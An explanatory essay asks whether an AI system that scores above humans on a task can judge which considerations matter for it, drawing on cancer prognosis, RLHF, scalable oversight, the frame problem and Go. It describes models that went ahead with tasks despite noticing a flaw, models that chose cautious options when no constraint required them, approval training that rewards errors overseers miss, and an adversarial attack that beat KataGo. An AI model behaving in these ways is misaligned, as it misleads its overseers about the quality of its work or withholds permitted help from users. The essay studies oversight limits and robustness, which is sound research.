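# Whether a system that is superhuman at a task can judge which considerations matter for that task

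## The question and the argument in outline

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that outscores every human at a task may or may not be able to judge which considerations matter for that task. The question becomes pressing once people ask the system for advice on what to do, as well as for answers they can score. It also matters for AI safety, because developers train and supervise systems partly by having people judge the output, and a person who knows less than the system may not notice what an answer has left out.

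Suppose a system predicts more accurately than any doctor how long a patient with advanced cancer will live under each available treatment. For one patient, it predicts fourteen months under intensive chemotherapy and eleven under a milder drug. Her doctor asks it which treatment to choose.

The system's record consists of its predictions and the outcomes that followed. This record is incomplete because each patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody sees how long she would have lived under the other. Randomised trials can compare the treatments across groups of patients, but not for her alone. If every prediction is nevertheless sound, the doctor knows that the intensive course offers about three more months of life.

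Answering the request takes more than that. The patient may live three hours from the clinic. She may care more about being clear-headed at home than about how long she has left. A trial of a new drug may open in the spring and exclude anyone who has had the intensive course. The system may take all of this into account when it names a treatment. It may well have learned a good deal about side effects, since some patients die of them and others stop treatment because of them. But its long record of accurate survival predictions would be the same whether or not it took all of these considerations into account.

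Existing systems come close to the first half of the example. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) found that a model predicted three-month mortality better than 74 oncologists did among 2,041 patients with metastatic solid tumours. The model's lead was statistically significant overall and for gastrointestinal and breast cancers, but not for genitourinary, lung or rare cancers, so a doctor with a lung cancer patient could be less confident in relying on the overall result. Another tool estimates the risk of death from a photograph of the patient's face. In The Straits Times' *AI tool predicts cancer survival chances with single face photo, study finds*, Miroslaw Bober, who was not involved in the research, objected that the study had not measured doctors' own assessments and so could not show what the predictions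 added to them. Raymond Mak, who helped to develop the tool, described it as giving doctors one more piece of information, which is much less than choosing a treatment.

Other systems do make recommendations, such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients by survival statistics. McDougall (2019) examined it in *Computer knows best?*. Patients with the same disease can want different things from treatment, and McDougall argued that a system with fixed and hidden value judgements risks a return to the paternalism that medicine had spent decades leaving behind. She proposed designing such systems so that each patient's values shape the recommendation.

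### What "superhuman" means

A system is superhuman at a task when it scores above the best humans on an agreed measure of results, such as a test score, win rate, prediction accuracy or people's ratings of its output. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, uses the word more strictly, for systems far better than the top humans, while "narrowly superhuman" has also described models that beat only some of the people who might do the task.

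A consideration is a fact, value or possibility that could affect what someone should do or conclude, such as the distance to the clinic, the wish to be at home or the trial that may open in the spring. It matters to a decision, roughly, when taking it into account can change which option is best. The evaluator, who in the example is the doctor, is the person who judges, possibly with help, whether the system's output is good.

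The comparison with "the best humans" is an important part of the definition, but published claims of superhuman performance have often failed to make it. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores on several well-known tests of language understanding. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten such tasks, the leading systems beat the human baseline on six. The humans were mostly crowdworkers. On one task they earned $3.60 an hour, and on another they answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test the systems took. The answer keys also contained errors. Stronger models have since made some of these complaints moot, but a claim of superhuman performance still depends on who the humans were and what the test counted.

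### Human feedback training and scalable oversight

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of making a language model's answers useful. Developers start with a model trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and evaluators say which they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to estimate how well evaluators would like any new answer and give it a score. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. The truth of an answer affects this training only through the evaluators' opinion of the answer, so training discourages errors they reliably spot and encourages flaws when they reliably prefer the flawed answers.

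Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let evaluators correctly judge the work of systems more able than they are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets out two definitions of the problem. The first, by Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerned making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. The second, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, concerned systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills involved. More time solves the first problem but may not help with the second if the evaluator does not know what to look for. Many of the proposed methods therefore use AI to help the evaluator. A system may split a question into parts that a person can judge, criticise another system's answer, or argue against another system in front of a human judge. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* explains why such help is wanted.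 As AI improves, it takes on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. The speaker expected training on human feedback to start failing when tasks become too hard for humans to evaluate reliably.

There are high hopes for these methods, but they have been little used. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using such a protocol in production, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate between systems as mainly theoretical. Part of the difficulty is what *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls a "dependency trap": people want AI to extend their abilities in fields where expert judgement is unreliable or scarce, but they need human judgement in those fields to be confident that the AI is reliable.

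### The argument

The case against inferring good judgement from a good score runs as follows.

1. A task measure establishes superhuman ability.
2. A system can lead on the measure while missing, misweighing or disregarding considerations that the measure omits or rarely tests.
3. So performance alone does not show good judgement of what matters.
4. Checking such a judgement often needs ability that the evaluator lacks.
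5. So training on approval rewards what looks important to the evaluator.

The conclusion is that unaided human judgement is not enough to find out whether a superhuman system judges well what matters, or to train it to do so. Such a system might still weigh every consideration correctly, but the people relying on it would lack grounds for saying so.

Chess is the clearest example of a task with a measure that works. Manheim points out that grandmasters could have ranked chess programs in 1970 by grading their moves, but that this method would have stopped working by the late 1990s because the moves grandmasters favoured were not always the ones that won. Researchers now measure how strong programs are by having them play one another and counting the wins. This count includes everything that matters to winning, and few other tasks have a measure as complete.

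A measure of medical skill can leave out things that matter to patients. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on practice cases from a medical training programme. Physicians graded how well each written answer set out its clinical reasoning. The model earned a perfect mark on 78 of 80 answers, against 28 of 80 for attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) and 16 of 80 for doctors still in training. Because simple accuracy does not reflect that some errors do more harm than others, the researchers also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those a doctor must not overlook at the first encounter. The model included a median of 92% of these, not significantly more than the doctors did. This count covered only eighteen cases, too few to rule out a real lead. Still, the model's large advantage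 in graded reasoning did not come with a demonstrable advantage in cannot-miss diagnoses, which are closer to what a patient would care about.

The same study included 79 cases from a Boston emergency department. At the first assessment, a related model, o1, named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two attending physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) quoted Adam Rodman, one of the researchers: "It works for making diagnoses in the real world." A press release went further and referred to emergency room decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called that too optimistic, because the model had offered second opinions on diagnosis and had neither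 made decisions in real time nor managed patients. Brodeur and colleagues had noted that emergency decisions often depend on how urgent a case is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately. The press release presented the model's record in diagnosis as a record of making decisions. The doctor in the treatment example would make the same mistake if she took accurate survival predictions as proof of good advice.

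In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen compares the evaluator to a student marking the teacher's solution. She adds that judging a part can be harder than judging the whole. Anyone can see who won a game of chess, for example, but the strength of a single move is much harder to assess. A choice of treatment resembles the single move. The doctor will learn how long the patient lived, but not what the other treatment would have done or whether the system overlooked something that should have changed the decision.

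Greater general ability may not solve the evaluator's problem either. *Informed oversight*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of a system that solves a Sudoku and hands over only some of the squares. An overseer that is cleverer than the system and able to solve Sudokus may still be unable to tell whether those squares belong to a complete solution, because the system worked through steps that the overseer did not. The page also states a condition that training on approval must meet to work. Such training rewards *B*(*y*), the overseer's estimate of *U*(*y*), the true value of an output *y*. From the system's point of view, raising *B*(*y*) amounts to raising *U*(*y*) only if *B*(*y*) is an efficient estimate relative to the system, meaning roughly that the system cannot predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

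That condition matters because the step from weak checking to bad training requires evaluators' errors to lean one way. Random errors would largely cancel over thousands of comparisons, and training would still push the system towards better answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks where errors do lean one way in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria of success, so that reasonable experts may disagree, and hard to supervise if human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. They argue that when a task is both, human approval does not show that an answer is correct, and training on approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They acknowledge that later experience reveals such errors in most fields, but their subject is AI safety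 research, where a mistaken verdict could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Approval can also fail in the other direction. Manheim imagines a system that recommends treatments that are safer and more effective but that doctors would advise against. Doctors would reject the recommendations and have no way of noticing that they had turned down better treatments. Training on their approval would then teach the system to stop recommending them.

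One reply is that a system cannot be fully superhuman at a task unless it can judge what matters for that task, because intelligence includes this judgement. The other is that checking is easier than doing, much as a person who could not have written a program can still run it and see whether it works.

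## What it means for a consideration to matter

Decision theorists test whether a consideration can change which option is best by calculating the value of information. This is how much better a person can expect to do if she learns a fact before choosing than if she chooses without it.

### The value of information

Let *c* be something the decision-maker does not yet know, such as a patient's occupation. The value of learning it is:

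VOI(*c*) = Σₓ P(*c* = *x*) · maxₐ E[*U*(*a*) | *c* = *x*] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*)]

Here *a* is an option, such as a drug, and *x* is one of the answers *c* might have, such as "pianist". P(*c* = *x*) is the probability of that answer. *U* is the utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and *U*(*a*) is the utility of the outcome of option *a*. E[*U*(*a*)] is the option's expected utility, which Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, define as the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The vertical bar means "given that", maxₐ takes the highest expected utility among the options, and Σₓ adds up the results for all possible answers. The part before the minus sign is the utility the decision-maker can expect if she learns *c* first, and the part after it is the utility she can expect if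 she chooses now.

Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs. Drug A gives a 95% chance of survival and a 30% chance of a lasting hand tremor. Drug B gives a 93% chance of survival and no tremor. One patient in ten is a pianist, and the doctor does not know whether this one is.

If only survival counts, drug A is better for every patient, with a survival probability of 0.95 against 0.93 for the alternative. The doctor would prescribe drug A whatever the patient's occupation, so learning the occupation is worth 0. Now suppose that a tremor also counts, and that it lowers utility by 0.2 for a pianist and by 0.02 for anyone else, on a scale where survival is worth 1 and death 0.

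| | Pianist (1 in 10) | Anyone else (9 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.95 − 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.89 | 0.95 − 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.944 |
| Drug B | 0.93 | 0.93 |

A doctor who does not ask will still prescribe drug A, which is worth 0.9 × 0.944 + 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.9386 on average. A doctor who asks can give drug B to the pianists and drug A to the rest, which is worth 0.9 × 0.944 + 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.9426 on average. The information is therefore worth 0.004.

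That figure is small because it is an average over all patients. For a pianist, the right drug is better by 0.04. Among 1,000 patients, 100 are pianists. If they all take drug B, two more of them can be expected to die and 30 fewer to develop a tremor. At 0.2 each, those 30 tremors weigh as much as six deaths. Asking about occupation is therefore the better policy under this utility function, but it lowers the survival rate, so a system scored on survival alone would score lower for giving the better advice.

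The result depends heavily on the 0.2. If a tremor lowered a pianist's utility by only 0.05, drug A would be worth 0.935 to her and would still be the better choice. She would suffer more from a tremor than other patients do, but her occupation would not matter to the decision. Being better at predicting survival would not help a system determine which number is right. Müller and Cannon describe the usual arrangement in AI, in which designers supply the utility function and it stays the same however good the system becomes at pursuing it. A system could learn what a tremor means to pianists in some other way, such as from what they have written about their lives, but it would have to learn this separately from predicting survival.

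Considerations can also matter together when none of them matters alone. In the cancer example, learning about a trial that excludes anyone who has had intensive chemotherapy may not change the doctor's choice if the patient is unlikely to qualify. Learning the patient's medical history may not change it either if nobody knows about the trial. A doctor who learns both may well choose differently, but she could miss this if she checks each fact separately.

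### Three senses of "matters"

Whether a consideration matters thus depends on the utility function in the formula. People who ask whether an AI system knows what matters may have quite different utility functions in mind.

When people say a consideration matters, they sometimes mean that it is relevant to a fixed measure, such as survival. A patient's kidney function is relevant to survival if drug A is dangerous for people with weak kidneys. Her piano playing is irrelevant to survival but relevant to what she wants, so a system that advises her needs to take it into account even if its designers measured only deaths.

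A consideration can also be important all things considered, whether or not the user cares about it. If drug A is in short supply, giving it to this patient may leave another without it who would have gained more. That doesn't affect this patient's survival, and she may not care about it, but it may well affect what the doctor ought to do. Moral considerations are part of this broader category, and researchers have built separate tests of whether language models can identify them. People disagree about importance in this broad sense far more than about who survived, so a system's judgement of it is much harder to score.

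*Aligning AI with Human Values*, a 2025 workshop draft by the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang, explains why what users want is not enough to determine what matters. A man who always puts himself first might keep doing so even after someone had corrected all his errors of logic and fact. His preferences would then be coherent and well informed, but still a poor guide to what is good.

### Missing, ignoring and not reporting a consideration

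Suppose a system recommends drug A to a pianist and does not mention that the drug can cause a tremor. The system may have no representation of her playing, or of what a tremor does to a pianist. It may represent both but give them no weight. Or it may have weighed the tremor, concluded that survival mattered more to this patient, and left that reasoning out of its answer.

The doctor sees the same recommendation in each case, but the fixes differ. A system that lacks a fact needs more information, and one that gives the fact no weight needs a different objective or different training. A system that weighs the tremor without reporting it may be recommending the right drug, but it gives the patient no chance to disagree.

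*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes missing a problem from noticing it and carrying on regardless. It tested twelve language models on 1,145 questions. Each question offered plenty of figures to calculate with and contained a flaw that made the plan impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5.1 avoided the trap about equally often, in 23.8% and 27.1% of questions, but they failed in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the task without raising the problem in 59.7% of questions and noticed it but complied anyway in 16.1%, compared with 28.6% and 44.0% for GLM-5.1.

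The researchers selected questions that a model had already failed, so these rates do not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They also based their labels on what each model wrote, so a model that noticed the flaw but never mentioned it would count as having missed it.

A model can also give a consideration some weight, but too little. The title of Wu and colleagues' paper refers to a question that spread on social media in February 2026, in which someone wants to wash her car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Most models told her to walk, although the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly seven models with public parameters leaned towards each answer as the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. In every model, the car wash errand shifted the answer towards driving by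 a roughly constant amount, compared with a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. In six of them, the preference for walking short distances was stronger than this shift, and the answer changed to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. These six models gave the need for the car some weight, but that need should have settled the question at any distance.

The doctor could detect a consideration that the system uses but doesn't report by changing the relevant fact and asking again. If the recommendation changes when the patient is no longer described as a pianist, but the explanation never mentions her playing, the system has taken it into account.

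### The frame problem

Anyone who uses the formula must already have thought of *c*. A doctor could work out the value of learning a patient's occupation, distance from the clinic, blood group and front door colour, but she would never finish the list, and each calculation would require her to consider the fact she was deciding whether to consider. Philosophers use the term "frame problem" for the question of how a thinker can tell what is relevant without examining everything.

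Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces the frame problem with three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last model, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant. It is sitting outside the room, "busily ignoring some thousands of implications I have determined to be irrelevant," when the bomb goes off again. A doctor who calculated the value of every possible piece of information would be in R2D1's position.

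The name "frame problem" comes from a narrower puzzle that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that a logical description of what painting and moving do to an object does not imply that moving the object leaves its colour unchanged. Programmers had to add a statement for almost every pairing of an action with a property it does not affect. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, this comes to nearly 100,000 statements. Researchers have more or less solved this puzzle with rules that let a system assume a property stays the same unless it has evidence of a change. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) regards the objections philosophers later raised under the same name as only superficially related to the original puzzle.

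The philosophers' version is about relevance, which depends on context. The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the bare patch of shelf matters instead. A programmer could list what is relevant in each context, but the robot would still have to recognise which context it was in. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, saw an infinite regress in this, because the robot can recognise a context only by features it has already picked out as relevant, and it needs a wider context to pick them out. Jerry Fodor added that no limit can be set in advance on what could turn out to be relevant.

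People, too, overlook consequences that they had all the information to foresee, and a machine that stopped searching after a while would be no worse off in principle. Fodor replied that this doesn't answer the original question, because the machine still needs some way to decide where to stop.

Critics also point out that AI's early successes came in narrow domains such as chess, where the rules fix in advance everything that could be relevant. Müller and Cannon use "frame" in a related way, for the bounded world of the chessboard. The doctor's decision has no such boundary. A trial at another hospital or a daughter's wedding in June might matter.

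### Whether language models solve it

A language model computes, for each word or piece of a word in a text, how much to draw on each of the others. Training sets the parameters that govern this, so nobody has to write rules of relevance. Dennett's robots, by contrast, search a store of sentences for the ones that apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the frame problem owes much of its importance to the older picture of thinking as inference over stored sentences, though some philosophers argue that it also arises for neural networks.

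Some direct evidence favours the models. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked thirteen models and model versions to act as a city guide. The prompt listed ten facts, including children playing in a square, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The models had to say which facts affected the route to the library and then revise the route when a path closed. Several commercial models scored consistently well on Oka's own criteria, and Oka concluded that such models may be acquiring the necessary abilities. But the prompt had already listed the relevant facts. Sorting ten facts into relevant and irrelevant is much easier than thinking of the relevant ones, which is what the robots failed to do.

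The car wash question does require this. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes it as a clean modern example of the frame problem, because the question never mentions where the car is. The same study found that prompting a model to reason in set steps raised its success rate from 0% to 85%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the method succeeded every time in a ten-line prompt but only 0–30% of the time in a 60-line prompt of the kind a commercial product might use. The model evidently had the knowledge, but whether it used that knowledge depended on what else was in the prompt.

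A correct answer would not show that a system took the relevant consideration into account. Dennett observes that people judge whether an agent is intelligent by asking what it would have done if things had been different. For example, he makes himself a turkey sandwich at midnight, but he would not have done so if someone had told him the turkey was poisoned. Li and colleagues tested ten models in this way. They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reversed the choice that human raters preferred. A model that always chooses the cautious option gets half of the questions right without taking the edits into account.

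Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option in every case where a hidden constraint required it, and in 18% of cases where nothing did. GPT-5.4 did so in 92% and 31% of cases, respectively, and the human raters in 96% and 10%. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two kinds of case slightly better than the raters did. The comparison somewhat favors the raters, because the researchers had used the same ratings to select the questions. These results suggest that the better models usually respond to unstated facts in everyday choices, but also act on constraints that don't exist.

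*Machines of Meaning* (2024) is more pessimistic. It argues that language models face a "prediction frame problem" because their training data and design limit what they can take in, while the situations people face have no such limits. How much this matters depends partly on what counts as solving the problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system can be sensitive to relevance that changes with context. On that definition, even if a model picked out what matters in every case, the problem would remain open until someone could explain how the model did so.

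### Whether one utility function is enough

The formula also requires a single function *U* to rank the options, an assumption that is hard to maintain on Chang's view of value. Different things matter when hiring a philosophy professor, a factory floor manager, or staff for a hospital or a bank. She argues that designers go wrong when they use one measurable stand-in for value across many kinds of choice. Amazon, for example, built a recruitment program to find applicants who resembled its past successful hires. Most of those hires were men, and the program marked down CVs that mentioned things like captaining a women's chess club. Chang proposes many small systems, each covering choices in which the same values are at stake and working from judgements about those values, such as how creative a candidate is.

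A defender of the single function can accept much of this. *U* could take the kind of choice as one of its inputs and weigh creativity heavily for the professor and lightly for the floor manager. The function might then be too complicated for anyone to write down, but variation between choices does not make it impossible.

Chang's idea of parity is harder to accommodate. If every option gets a single number, any two options are either equal or one is better, and the smallest improvement to one of two equal options makes it the better one. Chang thinks many hard choices are not like this. The cancer patient may judge that fourteen months under intensive chemotherapy are neither better nor worse than eleven under the milder drug, and learning that the intensive course offers one more week may not change her mind. Chang would say the treatments are on a par, meaning that they can be compared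 and are of roughly similar value overall, but are too different for a small improvement to decide between them.

Others explain such cases by uncertainty or vagueness. Chang replies to the first explanation that someone tasting two teas knows everything about which she likes better at that moment, and can still judge that neither is better, even if one improves slightly. This assumes that people know their own tastes completely, which is debatable. She replies to the second that people may settle a vague case by stipulation or by tossing a coin, but nobody should choose a child's foster home that way. Chang is working with the philosopher Kit Fine and a group of engineers on a replacement for expected utility theory that would represent approximate differences in value between options and let a system report that a choice is hard. She acknowledges many difficulties in building it.

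Chang's account also limits what a more capable system could find out. Chang argues that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give it a value for her that it did not have before. If the patient commits herself to spending her remaining time at home, being clear-headed there matters more than it did. A system might correctly predict this commitment, but in Chang's view the prediction cannot replace it, because home does not have that extra importance until she commits.

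## Whether superhuman performance shows knowledge of what matters

Simple statistical formulas are a useful first test of premise 2, that a system can score best on a measure and still miss something that matters or give it the wrong weight. They predicted better than experts decades before any program played Go well, and they are short enough that anyone can see which inputs they use.

### Formulas that beat experts

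In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes, and found that the formulas did better. In 1979 Dawes asked, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, how crude a formula could be and still outperform experts.

One of his tests used 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. In 1969 their teachers rated them on a scale from 1, for dropping out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding. The admissions committee's earlier ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the teachers' ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. He had usable committee ratings for only 23 students. He also tried a formula that combined each student's entrance examination score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. With weights fitted to half the students, the formula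 had a correlation of 0.38 with the teachers' ratings of other students. When he put the three numbers on a common scale and added them up, the correlation rose to 0.48.

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan had found much the same elsewhere. For each data set, they also built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the signs so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

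| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades at Illinois, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

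Even formulas with random weights beat the judges on average, but people had decided which facts to include and whether each should count for or against. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, calls this expertise "smuggled" into the choice of variables, and points out that a formula for marital happiness based on rainfall in Nigeria would not have done well. Dawes thought experts were good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cited a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Doctors rated several features of each patient's biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula built from the doctors' ratings of the separate features predicted it.

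The success of random weights also means that a good score is weak evidence of correct weighing. Suppose two formulas rank applicants on two uncorrelated qualities, *X* and *Y*, each with a variance of 1. One formula computes *X* + 2*Y* and the other 2*X* + *Y*, so each gives more weight to a different quality. Their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. They put most applicants in roughly the same order. In real data, predictors are often positively correlated, which brings the two rankings closer still. If either formula predicts well, the other probably does too, so their scores would hardly help anyone decide which quality deserves more weight.

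Faculty ratings also did not quite measure what an admissions committee wanted to know. Dawes would have liked to predict "professional self-actualization", but he could not define it precisely, and nobody could have assessed it until at least twenty years after the students finished.

He described a dispute in Denver where people had to decide what they wanted before any formula could help. In 1974 the police proposed a new type of bullet, and opponents objected that it caused worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. Their answers came down to three aims, which were stopping an attacker from firing back, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the aims equally and found a bullet that stopped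 attackers more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure. The ballistics experts knew far more than the policymakers about how bullets behave, but the policymakers supplied the list of what mattered.

### The broken leg

Meehl favoured formulas, but he also gave the best-known example of one failing. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on his age, academic field and introversion. The family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, and any sensible sociologist would disregard the equation.

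A rare consideration like this barely affects a score. Suppose one case in a thousand involves a broken leg. One system gets all of those cases wrong, another gets them all right, and both get 90% of the other cases right. Their overall accuracies are 89.91% and 90.01%. To detect this difference by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), researchers would have to test each system on about 1.4 million separate cases. Someone who already suspected that broken legs were the problem could check with a few dozen well-chosen cases.

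Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) report in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that experts who saw a formula's prediction and were free to adjust it did worse than the formula alone, in the few settings where researchers had tried this. This is evidence against letting experts overrule a formula whenever they notice something it leaves out.

In one experiment, participants had to pick which player had won a baseball award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Anyone who always followed this rule would have got 14 answers right. Participants who knew a lot about baseball and those who knew little both averaged fewer than 14, and the more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they followed the rule less often, seeing exceptions where there were none.

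Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania met the prisoners and had the facts of each case, but none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with whether a parolee failed in the following year, for instance by absconding or committing a crime. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still poor. The interviewers were somewhat better at predicting how serious new crimes would be. Among parolees convicted of new offences, their ratings of assaultive potential had a correlation of 0.27 with seriousness, but whether the parolee had used heroin was a better predictor, at 0.45.

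Dawes and colleagues acknowledge some exceptions in medicine. In one study, a specialist who had examined intensive care patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system did. The specialist may have noticed valid signs that the scoring system lacked. In such cases, Dawes and colleagues advise adding the missing sign to the formula and testing whether it helps. A later version of the scoring system predicted outcomes better than clinical judgement.

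This works for signs that appear in the data often enough for their value to be measured. It helps much less with a rare but decisive fact, such as a broken leg. The experiments on overriding formulas show that people claim too many exceptions, but some exceptions may still be real. An expert who overrides a formula correctly once and wrongly five times will do worse than the formula, even though the formula got that one case wrong.

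### The pneumonia models

People chose the sign of every variable in these simple formulas. A model that learns the signs from records may learn one that no doctor would have chosen.

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on a measure of how often a model ranks a patient who died as riskier than one who survived. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. These scores compare the models only with each other, so they don't show that the networks were superhuman at the task.

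One of the less accurate models consisted of rules that people could read, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a reason for extra concern, and hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The rule was right as a prediction but dangerous as a guide to admission, as some invented figures show. Suppose 15% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home and 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. Only the 5% and the 10% appear in the records. A model that assigns asthmatic patients the lower risk will also be correct about next year's patients, as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would be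 among the first sent home, and 15% of them would die.

The model estimates P(death | asthma, usual care), but the decision depends on P(death | asthma, treatment at home). The records contain very little about the second quantity because doctors rarely sent patients with asthma home. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, since those patients had received the same care. A model that treated asthma as a danger, as doctors do, would have scored slightly lower.

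People noticed the problem because they could read the rules. The neural networks had probably learned the same pattern from the same records, and nobody could tell what else they had learned, so the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. Caruana and colleagues later built models that were about as accurate. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but these models showed the effect of each variable separately, so a doctor could inspect and correct it.

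The model did the task its designers set, and the mistake was the plan to use its output for admissions. But the accuracy score did not indicate that the plan was bad.

### KataGo and the encircling groups

In Go, a program's score depends on how its own moves turn out, so there is no such gap between prediction and decision. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public when researchers attacked it, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

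Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attempt won by getting KataGo to pass too early, a trick that depended on the scoring rules and worked only when KataGo searched very little. They blocked this trick and trained again. The new adversary lost to human amateurs but won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting they estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

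The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounded and captured. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would make a professional almost certain to beat any opponent. A person can therefore learn what KataGo was getting wrong and explain it in ordinary Go terms: the ring is running out of empty points and is about to die. People have since used the strategy to beat several other leading programs too.

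In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began to win again at a somewhat lower rate. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested a later KataGo network and two new defences. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

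| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more training on such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

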